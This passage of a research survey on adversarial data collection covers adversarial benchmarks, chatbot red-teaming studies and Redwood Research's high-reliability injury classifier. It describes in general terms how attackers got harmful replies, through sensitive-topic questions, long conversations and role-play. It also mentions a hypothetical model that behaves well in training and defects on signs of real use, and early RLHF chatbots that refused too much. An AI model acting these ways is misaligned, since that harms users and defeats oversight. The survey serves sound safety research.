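The exchange rates are also fragile, because a single pair of models can shift them. On the NLI task, ALBERT and T5 differed by 0.13 points in performance and 8.4 gigabytes in memory, which implies a rate of 65 gigabytes per point. According to calculations from the published figures, this pair raises the average rate from about 1.4 to 12, so a gigabyte saved counts for 0.08 points of performance instead of 0.7. Ma and colleagues present the default rates as a starting point that users should adjust. Someone choosing a model would do better to compare the five separate measurements.

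### Trick questions about photographs

In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) used Dynabench to collect questions about photographs. Models were approaching human scores on VQA v2, the usual test of answering such questions. The researchers asked crowdworkers to fool the model that had won a 2020 competition on that test.

Two other workers checked that the model's answer was wrong and that the question could be answered from the photograph but not without it. A third worker settled disagreements, and ten more people then answered each question that passed. Of 75,669 questions, 28,522 (37.7%) were verified as having fooled the model. One was how many cartoon drawings were on a cat's tie.

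| | VQA v2 | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8 | 91.2 |
| Target model | 73.6 | 10.3 |
| New copy of the target | 71.4 | 26.6 |
| VisualBERT | 70.4 | 28.7 |
| M4C, which can read text in images | 67.7 | 33.5 |
| BERT, without the image | 39.5 | 26.9 |
| Most common answer for the type of question | – | 27.4 |

Most of the models did about as well as a program that answers every yes-or-no question with "no" and every number question with "2". People agreed with one another more than on VQA v2, so the models' low scores don't come from hopelessly ambiguous questions. (The two projects collected their answers differently, so the human scores aren't strictly comparable.)

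The new questions also changed the ranking of the models. M4C did worse than most of the others on VQA v2 but best on the adversarial questions, many of which involve reading text in the image. VQA v2 had given too little weight to this ability, which people immediately thought to test. By contrast, VILLA, whose training included small computer-generated attacks, scored only 25–26 on the adversarial questions.

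### How much progress can repeated rounds guarantee?

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied the cycle of writing and retraining mathematically. They assume that a perfect model exists and that each round goes as follows:

1. Developers train a model on the current data and get its error on that data down to at most ε.
2. Writers return a representative sample of everything the model still gets wrong.
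3. The organisers mix the original data and the errors from every round so far in equal parts, which gives the data for the next round.

At the end, the models from all the rounds vote on each answer.

If ε is zero, three rounds are enough. Each new model is right on every example the earlier models got wrong, so no two models fail on the same example, and at least two of the three are always correct.

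Suppose that ε is 1% and the original data is representative. The first model is wrong on at most 1% of all cases. Those errors make up half of the next mix, so the second model can get at most 2% of them wrong. The two models therefore share mistakes on at most 0.02% of all cases. The same reasoning gives at most 0.03% for the first and third models and 0.06% for the second and third. The vote fails only when at least two models are wrong, so its error is at most the sum of these limits, 0.11%. In general the limit is 11ε², which is much smaller than ε when ε is small.

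After that, the guarantee stops improving. Each new round makes the older sets of errors a smaller share of the data. After 99 rounds, the first model's errors make up 1% of the data, so a new model could get all of them wrong and still meet the 1% target. Shirali and colleagues prove that the final error can remain at ε²/8 or more, regardless of the number of rounds or how the organisers weight the data and the votes.

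This is a worst case, and real benchmarks may do better. In Wallace and colleagues' twenty-round study, models trained on adversarial data were still improving after the fourth round. But the theory also optimistically assumes that writers find a representative sample of a model's errors, and real writers don't.

Shirali and colleagues tested the prediction by simulation on an image dataset and SNLI. In place of human writers, a program gave more weight to the examples each model got wrong. They kept only examples that an initial model had classified correctly, so zero error was achievable, but the average error of the vote levelled off above zero on both datasets.

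Wrong labels add to the problem. They are already common among a good model's apparent errors after one round, and because training can't fix them, they come back in every later round. Shirali and colleagues prove that such examples can grow to make up a substantial share of the data. Verifying labels is therefore even more important in a long-running benchmark than in a single round.

They also propose a more elaborate design. The organisers run three rounds, combine the three models by voting, and have writers look for errors in the combined model. They add those errors to the data and run another three rounds, then do the same once more. Finally, the three combined models vote. This lowers the guaranteed error to the order of ε³. If ε is 1%, that is roughly one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, ignoring constant factors.

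This takes nine rounds instead of three, and the organisers can't run them in parallel because each round depends on the errors found in earlier ones. Another layer would take 27 rounds, more than the 20 in the longest human study that Shirali and colleagues knew of.

### What became of Dynabench?

Facebook AI announced its new ranking system in *Dynaboard* (2021) and promised "steadily evolving benchmarks that won't saturate". By then, people had contributed over 400,000 examples to Dynabench. Dynabench later moved to MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for its tests of computer hardware, and Kiela and colleagues' code repository now directs visitors there.

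MLCommons counted more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 examples on the platform when it took over. It planned to use the platform for a broader range of work, including DataPerf, a competition for datasets and the algorithms that process them. In MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, the group in charge still describes adversarial collection as part of its purpose. Its goals include adding three tasks a year (possibly with a major one on safety), improving the platform for experiments with large language models, and finding a "sustainable funding model". A live benchmark needs servers, writers and verifiers for as long as it runs, while a fixed test costs little to keep available.

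The datasets have proved easier to keep in use than the live collection process that created them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) and *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues, 2026) both test models on the three ANLI rounds from 2019. At least in NLI, researchers still use these datasets as ordinary fixed tests.

### Have adversarial tests lasted longer?

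Kiela and colleagues accepted that adversarial tests cost more to make but suggested that they might last longer. Results on ANLI offer some support. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the best result on round three, while smaller versions of the model did no better than guessing. Four years later, Madaan and colleagues tested six models without chat training, the largest being Llama 3.1 405B. None exceeded 70% on round three, though the best reached 80–90% on some older NLI tests.

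Scores from 2026 still leave a lot of room. The table compares them with the original RoBERTa results.

| Model | Round one | Round two | Round three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned (2019) | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, fine-tuned | 70.4 | 57.2 | 55.3 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | – | – | 57.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | – | – | – | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | – | 71.4 |

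Boufouss and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on SNLI and ANLI. The last three models had no such training and answered without reasoning first. They scored 74–82% on MNLI. Faulty labels can't explain most of the errors on ANLI, since the expert who checked its development examples for Williams and colleagues disagreed with only 2–3% of the labels.

These scores don't show that ANLI would be hard for the best models of late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a leading model that reasons before answering might do far better.

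ANLI may also have lasted because developers weren't competing on it. According to Madaan and colleagues, GPT-3 was the only major language model whose release paper reported an NLI score. If tests become less useful as developers repeatedly optimise for them, a test that developers ignore will last longer, however its examples were collected.

Humanity's Last Exam had no such protection. Phan and colleagues screened its questions against leading models, and the best score on the full set was 8% in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the newer model could use tools and the screening had lowered the early scores. Even so, the test lost most of its difficulty in less than two years. The remaining 26 points may overstate how much is left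 to solve, because later reviewers found many faulty questions.

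## How do human attacks on chatbots become safety training data?

Most of the target models described so far chose a label or marked a span of text, and their answers counted as mistakes when they differed from the correct ones. A chatbot writes its own replies, and many different replies to the same message may be acceptable and many others harmful, so people have to judge each one.

In a red-team conversation, a person tries to make a chatbot produce harmful output. The attack can take several turns, and whether a reply is harmful may depend on earlier turns. A chatbot can resist every attack by refusing to discuss anything, but an NLI model has to choose a label, so it can't avoid mistakes this way.

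### Did the attack work?

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers attack chatbots made by the AI company Anthropic. The attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4. Three reviewers then rated a sample of 1,000 attacks.

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

where P is how often two raters agree and C is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as success and the rest as failure. Suppose that 35% of attacks succeed, which is about what the attackers reported across the whole study. C is then 0.35² + 0.65², or 0.545, and a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters agree about 77% of the time. They would disagree about almost a quarter of the attacks.

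Some attacks also take expertise to judge. If a chatbot gives instructions for making something dangerous, a crowdworker may not know whether they would work.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to make the judgement more specific when it trained the chatbot Sparrow in 2022. The developers wrote a list of rules for good dialogue and asked people about each rule separately. Attackers could then aim at a particular rule, and raters only had to decide whether the chatbot had broken it. After training, participants could still trick Sparrow into breaking the rules 8% of the time, according to DeepMind (2022). The original dialogue model broke them about three times as often.

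This is stronger evidence than a score on old attacks, because people were attacking the trained model itself. However, Sparrow also learned from people's general preferences between replies, so the comparison doesn't show how much training on attacks contributed.

### Three ways to train on one conversation

Suppose a developer doesn't want its chatbot to insult people. An attacker complains about a neighbour who sings in the garden and asks for a rhyme about the singing. The chatbot writes one that compares the neighbour's voice to a rusty gate. The attacker counts this as a success, and verifiers agree that the rhyme is insulting.

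The developer could label the conversation "unsafe" and use it to train a classifier that runs alongside the chatbot. When the chatbot next drafts an insulting rhyme, the classifier flags it and the software sends a stock reply instead. The chatbot itself hasn't changed, so anyone who can run it without the classifier will still get the insult.

Alternatively, someone could replace the rhyme with a friendly one about a neighbour who entertains the whole street. The developer then fine-tunes the chatbot on the conversation with its new ending, which makes similar replies more likely. This method provides an example of a good reply, but a person or a model has to write it.

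The third option needs two replies to the same message. Suppose that the chatbot wrote both rhymes and the attacker picked the rusty gate as the more harmful. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. The difference between two scores predicts which reply people will prefer:

P(friendly preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(insulting) − r(friendly)))

If the friendly rhyme scores 1 and the insulting one 0, the predicted probability that a person prefers the friendly one is 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people made become more probable. The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

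RLHF doesn't require anyone to write an ideal reply, but each pair shows only which of two replies is better. If both rhymes had been insulting, the milder one would have counted as the good example.

### Filtering a chatbot's replies

In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021), Xu, Ju and colleagues tested the first method. Dinan and colleagues had asked people to write messages that an abuse detector would miss. In the new study, which involved some of the same researchers, people instead tried to make a chatbot write something offensive.

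Each conversation had 14 messages. The attacker marked each of the chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe and guessed how much of the population would object to the unsafe ones. Three other people checked the labels. The researchers collected 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the attackers wrote two-thirds of those. By these figures, roughly a quarter of the chatbots' replies were offensive.

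Many attackers began by swearing at the chatbot. This was little help because existing classifiers already caught profanity, so the researchers changed the instructions to suggest asking open questions about sensitive subjects. The chatbot then gave offensive replies more often, even though attackers wrote fewer offensive messages.

The size of that improvement depends on who judged the replies. The researchers estimated that the new instructions doubled the odds that an attacker would mark a reply as unsafe, but raised the odds that verifiers would do so by only about 20%. The attackers may have become quicker to claim success.

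Longer conversations also helped attackers. With each additional message, the odds of a reply that verifiers judged unsafe rose by about 15%, which compounds to a fivefold increase between the second message and the last. Xu and colleagues think attackers were working out the weaknesses of the particular chatbot they faced. If so, a test that stops after one message will make a chatbot look safer than it is.

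A classifier trained on these conversations and older data reached an F1 of 80.8 on held-out attack conversations. The best classifier trained without the new conversations scored 61.5. A version trained with the earlier turns of each conversation removed still scored 78.3, so most of the gain did not depend on those turns.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the adversarial part of the data matters most. Their experiment can't establish this, because the new data also came from the same source as the test. To separate the two effects, they would have needed labelled conversations in which people talked to chatbots without attacking them. On the three older tests, the new classifier scored 1.5 to 2 points lower than one of the same size trained without the attack conversations.

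The researchers then added classifiers to BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot. If a classifier flagged the user's message or the draft reply, the software changed the subject to a random topic from a safe list. Raters judged each system's next reply in 180 attack conversations. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the work, also reports how often each system changed the subject in normal conversations.

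| System | Acceptable replies under attack | Subject changes in normal chat |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot alone | 55.0% | – |
| with Dinan and colleagues' classifier | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| with a newer classifier, no attack conversations | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| with a classifier trained on attack conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| with that classifier and a sensitive-topic filter | 96.6% | 4.8% |
| BlenderBot fine-tuned on replacement replies | 78.3% | 0.5% |

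A system that always changed the subject would do very well in the first column, so the second column matters just as much. The classifier trained on attack conversations did better in both, and people found the filtered chatbot about as engaging as the original.

Normal chat is an easy test of false alarms, though. It doesn't show how the classifier would handle a serious question about a medicine or a crime in the news. Adding the sensitive-topic filter, which was meant to avoid subjects such as politics and medical advice, made interruptions 16 times as common and improved results under attack by about two points.

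The attack test also replayed conversations that people had already had with a range of chatbots. Every system faced the same attacks, but the attackers couldn't adapt to the improved one. For that reason, and because the definitions of harm differ, the 5.6% failure rate here can't be compared with Sparrow's 8%.

### Replacing the bad replies

In the second method, shown in the last row of the table, Xu and colleagues automated the rewriting. They used a classifier to find offensive messages in BlenderBot's training text and replaced the reply to each one with a change of subject. Deleting these examples would have left the chatbot with no training in how to answer abuse.

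The fine-tuned chatbot gave acceptable replies 78.3% of the time, compared with 83.9% when the same classifier was used as a filter. But that classifier had not been trained on the new attack conversations, so the study can't show how well those conversations would work as a source of rewritten replies.

Another version learned from the start of its training to change the subject. It was far too cautious with Reddit posts, changing the subject in 97% of its replies even though a classifier flagged only about a sixth of the human replies in such discussions. It still gave an unacceptable reply in almost a third of the attack conversations.

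### Does RLHF make chatbots harder to attack?

Anthropic used the third method. At each turn, the attackers in Ganguli and colleagues' study saw two replies and chose the more harmful one to continue the conversation. This gave the attackers two chances per turn to get a harmful reply and gave the researchers a ranked pair of replies for training the reward model.

The 38,961 attacks targeted models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each size came in four types. The first was a plain language model given one example conversation, and the second was given 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The third used rejection sampling, in which the model generates 16 replies and the attacker sees only the two that the reward model scores as least harmful. The fourth was trained with RLHF.

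Attackers got a model at random and didn't know which type it was, so the comparison avoids the changes in writers that made ANLI's fooling rates hard to interpret. The results were as follows:

- The 14 examples made little difference, although they had made earlier models less toxic on fixed tests.
- Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that this was because they tended to be evasive.
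- RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend.

The last result comes from the reward model's score for the worst reply in each conversation, but the attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The RLHF models had been trained to get high scores from a reward model of this kind, so the score isn't an independent check on them. The attackers' ratings are subjective, but they come from outside the training process.

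About 50 people produced 80% of the attacks, and some repeatedly filled in the same template to finish more tasks. Adjusting for the most prolific and most skilled attackers did not change the main results. But a reward model trained on these conversations is still trained on many more of some people's ideas than others', as happens in standard datasets where some writers produce more examples than others.

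### Helpful and harmless at the same time

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained on this kind of data. The researchers had about 44,000 comparisons from attack conversations and 118,000 from a separate task, in which people asked for help and chose the more helpful reply.

Nobody else routinely checked the crowdworkers' choices. The researchers selected crowdworkers by reading samples of their conversations, and hoped that a large, varied dataset would make up for mistakes. When the researchers judged about 320 pairs themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers around 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That is low, although they suspected that this sample was unusually difficult.

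The attack data nevertheless had a large effect. Chatbots trained only to be helpful were far easier to attack than those also trained on it.

Almost all of these attacks were on a target that did not change. About 42,000 of the 44,000 attack comparisons came from a chatbot that had not yet gone through RLHF. In the last phase, the researchers retrained the chatbot roughly every week for five weeks and collected new comparisons each time, but only for helpfulness. In an experiment with equal amounts of data, people preferred a chatbot whose training data included replies from these newer models. It is unknown whether regular updates would also have made the chatbot more resistant to attack.

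The two kinds of data also conflict. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting choices in attack conversations, and one trained only on attack conversations did much worse than chance at predicting choices about helpfulness. People prefer a full answer when the request is for a recipe and a refusal when it is for help with a robbery, so a reward model that has learned only one of these patterns will apply it to the wrong requests.

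Training on both kinds of data solved much of this problem, especially for large models. When the researchers gave the attack data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest reward model and by only 1.5% for the largest. A larger model may be better at recognising which kind of request it has received.

### Why did the chatbots refuse too much?

Early in the project, many of the RLHF chatbots gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

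Bai and colleagues attribute this to harmlessness being much easier to learn than helpfulness. A chatbot can score highly on an attack just by recognising that the request is suspicious and declining, but being helpful requires a good answer. Their training had therefore pushed harmlessness too far while helpfulness still had room to improve. Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly fixed the imbalance.

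Attackers' choice of replies made the problem worse because the conversation always continued from the more harmful one. Later turns therefore rarely showed a good way to recover from a bad start. The reward model learned what to avoid but had few examples of thoughtful responses, such as explaining why a request is harmful or trying to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues call a chatbot that can respond this way a "hostage negotiator".

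They recommend having people choose the better reply instead. But in an early attempt, attackers who were trying to provoke harmful behaviour sometimes got confused when they had to pick the least harmful reply. An attacker could also steer the conversation while someone else judges the replies.

Better replies to attacks would not by themselves teach a chatbot to recognise harmless requests. Like the hate detectors, it would also need harmless look-alikes, such as safe requests that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers. Bai and colleagues did not design either of their two tasks to collect these.

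Reinforcement learning can also exploit mistakes in the reward model. To measure this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a chatbot to score well on the first model and checked its replies with the second. The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, then diverged. After that, some of the apparent improvement was specific to the first reward model, and people would not necessarily have rated the replies as better.

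### What about attacks that nobody tried?

Training on one group's attacks seems to help with another's. Bai and colleagues ran their reward model on Xu and colleagues' conversations, which involved different chatbots and attackers. The model gave significantly lower scores to the replies that people had marked as harmful. But recognizing bad replies is easier than keeping a chatbot from writing them when someone is pushing it to.

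Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote tens of thousands of attacks, but the data still missed some types. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked for harmful programs, although the models had trained partly on computer code. The data also lacked role-play attacks, and staff discovered through informal testing that these could get harmful replies from the RLHF model.

Ganguli and colleagues had kept the instructions open-ended to encourage creativity. A list of attack types would have made gaps in coverage less likely, but people who follow a list may not look beyond it. The researchers suggest combining the two approaches and recruiting experts, who might have thought of attacks involving code.

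Bai and colleagues tried a way to catch harmful requests that depends less on having seen similar ones. They measured how far a model's internal representation of a request was from its representations of ordinary requests for help. When harmful and ordinary requests were paired at random, their best version gave the harmful one a higher score in about 85% of pairs, without using any harmful examples. With ten harmful examples, this rose to 94%.

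This could be useful against a new type of attack if the attack looks unusual to the model. It would probably also flag unusual but harmless requests. The harmful requests in the test came from Anthropic's own attack data, so the results don't show how the method would handle types of attack missing from that data.

### Who supplies the attacks now?

Developers use different methods and often don't publish the details, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). The survey lists subject experts, crowdworkers and language models as the usual attackers. It describes red-teaming mainly as a way to find harmful behaviour before release, so the attacks don't necessarily become training data. Because developers disclose so little, outsiders can't tell what share of current safety training data people wrote.

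Developers still use similar methods. According to the survey, many address safety in the training that follows pretraining, and after release, separate guardrail models check both users' messages and the replies, much as Xu and colleagues' classifier did.

At least one published method relies less on human judges. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic took a chatbot trained only on human judgements of helpfulness and used feedback from a model to make it harmless. For comparison, the researchers also trained chatbots on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. Replacing human judges does not require replacing human attackers, since a model can evaluate replies to attacks that people wrote.

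Competitions can also supply attacks, though bots carried out nearly all the attacks in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge. The prize money in Gray Swan's public contest shows demand for human attacks, but it doesn't show whether developers use them for training or only for testing.

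## Can human adversaries make failures rare enough for high-stakes use?

After DeepMind's Sparrow was trained, people could still trick it into breaking its rules 8% of the time. That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a rude reply, but not if a single failure could be a disaster, such as an AI agent deleting a hospital's records.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether a system is reliable enough for high-stakes use. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses is 99.999% accurate, but over a million uses it will fail about ten times. Its chance of having no failures in those million uses is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, so a filter's score stays the same if it lets through one more dangerous reply and blocks one fewer harmless one.

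### How much testing would it take?

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of other uses. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. Testers who see no failures in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they need about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 4.7 million trials.

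Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high for high-stakes use. A system with that rate has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million uses. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a failure rate of about one in 20 million, and confirming that rate takes about 58 million trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble real use, and someone has to judge every result correctly.

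Adversaries can find some failures much sooner than random testing can. Suppose one request in a million is written in a certain code, and a chatbot gives a harmful answer to half of those. Random testing will find a failure about once in two million requests, while someone who thinks of trying the code will need about two attempts.

But if nobody thinks of the code, 10,000 attacks of other kinds may all fail without revealing anything about it. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to these attacks, because they aren't a random sample of the requests the chatbot will receive. They aren't independent either, since a hundred attempts by one person may be variations on a single idea.

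### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), working at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used human adversaries to try to train a classifier that almost never failed. Their paper, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a disaster. A language model was given three sentences of fan fiction and had to write a fourth that did not introduce an injury to any character. The classifier, a version of DeBERTa, estimated the probability that each proposed sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the program discarded the sentence and drew another, up to 100 times.

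Most people can recognise an injury in a story, but no program can check for one reliably. The researchers assumed that people could check tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not the hundreds of millions that a system might produce in use.

To set the threshold, the researchers asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered sentences. If filtering didn't harm quality, people would prefer the filtered sentence 50% of the time. The researchers chose the strictest threshold that kept this figure above 48%, allowing for sampling error. At that threshold, the filter rejected any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. This threw out about a quarter of harmless sentences, but people still preferred the filtered version more than 49% of the time. Plenty of good sentences remained because a story can continue in many ways. Ziegler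 and colleagues don't expect that every important task can be filtered this strictly with so little loss of quality.

The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, each consisting of three sentences and a continuation. Three rounds of attack followed, with retraining after each:

1. Contractors wrote snippets containing injuries that they hoped the classifier would miss. They could see its score, and could submit a snippet once the score fell below 5%. This added 1,492 snippets to the training data.
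2. GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' snippets. The researchers kept the versions that the classifier accepted and had people label them. This added 12,514 snippets, but only 21% of them contained an injury.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words, much as the Quizbowl interface did. When they clicked on a word, the tool also listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. This added 4,904 snippets, 62% of them with an injury.

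In one example of the third method, a character expects to search through more than a hundred bodies in a building. After 21 minutes of edits, the score fell from 67% to 0.3%. The edits kept the bodies but changed the character's binoculars to a rifle and the building to a maze, and added a rambling clause about smuggling.

The researchers removed one ordinary snippet for each adversarial one they added, so the classifiers all trained on the same amount of data.

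### Did failures become rarer?

Ziegler and colleagues tested the classifiers on 100,033 new snippets that nobody had written to fool them. Of these, 2,447 (2.4%) contained an injury.

They couldn't simply count the injuries among the accepted snippets, because the program keeps drawing sentences until the classifier accepts one. Suppose that it accepts nine in ten continuations of a picnic scene but only one in ten of a battle scene. The picnic will supply nine times as many accepted snippets in the test, although in use each scene ends up with one sentence. The researchers corrected for this by giving each accepted snippet a weight w = 1/a, where a is the share of continuations that the classifier accepts for that scene. Their estimate was

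failure rate = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if snippet i contains an injury and 0 if it doesn't.

| Training data | Injuries missed (of 2,447) | Estimated failures per 100,000 outputs | 95% interval | Harmless snippets rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets only | 2 | 3.0 | 0–7.0 | 25.5% |
| plus handwritten attacks | 3 | 4.9 | 0–10.0 | 27.0% |
| plus paraphrases | 2 | 3.4 | 0–8.0 | 27.8% |
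| plus tool-assisted attacks | 2 | 2.2 | 0–5.6 | 24.5% |

A strict filtering threshold cut the rate from about 2,400 injuries per 100,000 outputs to about 3 before any adversarial training. Adversarial training on three rounds of attacks then made no measurable difference on ordinary inputs, and even the lowest estimate implies about 2.2 injuries per 100,000 outputs.

Each estimate depends on only two or three missed injuries, so there could be a real improvement that these numbers don't show. Distinguishing a rate of 3.0 from one of 2.2 would require checking roughly three million outputs from each classifier.

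Ambiguous labels become a problem at this level too. The four classifiers missed only four different snippets between them, and the researchers thought two of those might not describe an injury. In one, a character tells a friend, "You didn't look so good last time I saw you," which could mean that the friend was hurt or just drunk.

### Did attacks take longer?

The researchers also measured how long contractors needed for each successful attack, by dividing the total time they spent by the number of successes. In the main comparison, contractors attacked a randomly chosen classifier each day without knowing which one it was. Two other people checked each snippet, and a third settled disagreements. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tool:

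| Minutes per successful attack (95% interval) | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time attackers needed in both cases. The tool offset most of that increase, since fooling the final classifier with the tool took only six minutes longer than fooling the original without it. The tool made attacks 1.5 to 1.7 times faster in this experiment, much less than the tenfold speedup suggested by an informal trial with a single contractor.

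The final classifier caught most of the attacks that had fooled earlier versions. The attacks that did fool it usually fooled the earlier versions too, and Ziegler and colleagues conclude that its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones. Retraining therefore removed some failures on attacks of this kind without creating many new ones.

Attacking was also far cheaper than random testing. The team estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by random sampling would take 30,000 labelled examples and cost about $10,000, while a contractor using the tool could find one for about $8. At the random-sampling rate, three million trials would cost about $1 million. However, the contractors could write the final sentence themselves, so some of the failures they found involved sentences that the story-writing model would hardly ever produce.

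### Why a longer search doesn't prove reliability

If contractors attacked a classifier for 300 hours without success, the 3/n reasoning would put their success rate below about one per 100 hours, provided their chances stayed constant. This limit would apply only to similar people using similar tools, and it would not limit the failure rate in ordinary use. Ziegler and colleagues' final classifier was far from that level. Contractors fooled it once every 26 minutes, which would be about 18 times in an eight-hour day.

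The time attackers needed to find a failure doubled, but the failure rate on ordinary inputs did not measurably change. This can happen because removing the weaknesses that attackers find most easily makes the next one take longer to find, even if those weaknesses almost never cause failures in normal use.

Search time also depends on who is searching. One researcher rated the severity of ten successful attacks on each classifier, without knowing which classifier they had fooled, and found that attacks on the later classifiers were somewhat milder. In the worst attack on the original classifier, a character had lost a hand, while in the worst on the final one, it was only implied that someone's father had died. But the contractors had missed more blatant failures because of how they searched. After about an hour with the tool, another member of the team got a sentence past the classifier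 that began, "His heart exploded, and he died instantly", and went on to discuss camouflaged ships and disguised pilots.

Ziegler gave a further reason for using both measures in an interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. A model that behaved well only to get through training might misbehave only after a clear sign that it was in real use, and adversaries can try to imitate such signs. The model might instead misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably never do so during testing. Clever inputs help little against that, and the remaining option is to measure the ordinary failure rate.

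Human testers may be unable to produce some of the inputs that would make a model fail. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of a model that fails only when it sees a valid Bitcoin ledger long enough to show that the year is 2030. Even testers who knew about this weakness could not produce the input, because extending the ledger takes an enormous amount of computation. The researchers therefore hope for methods that let an adversary describe a situation in which the model would fail without constructing an example.

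### What the team would do differently

Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" because the team had hoped for far higher reliability. The researchers later wrote that their original announcement had been too positive and that they had fallen well short of their aim.

The team had also found that the classifier barely learned from the adversarial examples. When they raised the threshold for rejecting a snippet from about 0.2% to 50%, the classifier accepted over 99% of the tool-assisted snippets held back from training, although most of these contained an injury. The model was small and had only about 6,000 human-written attacks to learn from. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from recognising signs of their attack methods, which would not help against injuries described more naturally.

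They proposed three changes:

- Reward contractors for blatant failures. The instructions had been to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which encouraged borderline cases.
- Retrain much more often. The target changed only once during the tool-assisted round, so contractors could keep reusing simple tactics.
- Choose a task in which failure requires skill. The classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a hint. If only vivid descriptions of injuries counted, and the researchers trained the story-writing model itself, a failure would more likely come from a model that knew how to describe an injury and could therefore learn to avoid it.

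The second proposal has some support from the twenty-round study by Wallace and colleagues, where writing examples against a regularly retrained model produced better training data than writing them against a fixed one. The injury-task team did not test any of the three proposals on that task, because doing so would have meant starting almost from scratch. They moved to simpler tasks that a program could check. They also warned against treating the project as proof that adversarial training can't achieve high reliability, since their own choices might explain the weak results.

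Shlegeris, who had worked on the project, looked back on it more than three years later in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (Shlegeris and Greenblatt, 2026). He thought it had gone "surprisingly badly" and had little influence, even on Anthropic's later work on classifiers that block attempts to get harmful answers from chatbots. He wished the team had begun with a project of about a month, so that beginners' mistakes would have mattered less.

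### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

It may be possible to estimate how often rare failures occur without running millions of trials. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each query will produce a particular harmful behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. This can reveal that a query is risky even if the model would usually answer it safely.

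The largest of these probabilities tends to rise predictably as Jones and colleagues test more queries. They extend this trend to forecast the largest probability for up to a thousand times as many queries. A test on a few thousand queries could then help predict failures that would otherwise appear only after a few million.

The forecast needs far fewer trials than the 3/n rule because it assumes more. The trend has to continue beyond the range the researchers tested, and future queries have to resemble the ones they used. A new kind of attack can break the second assumption on the first try.

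## What do human adversaries cost, and how should they be paid?

Adversarial examples cost more than standard ones because writers often need several tries to fool the target model, and other people then have to check the result. The table lists figures that some projects have published. ANLI reported only time, so its cost per example is estimated at $15 an hour, the rate Kaushik and colleagues aimed to pay.

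| Project | Reported figure | What it covers | Cost per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round one | 199 seconds | writing time per verified example | $0.83 |
| ANLI, round two | 355 seconds | the same | $1.48 |
| ANLI, round three | 284 seconds | the same | $1.18 |
| Bartolo and colleagues | about $27,000 | 36,000 questions that fooled a model, with worker training and checks | $0.75 |
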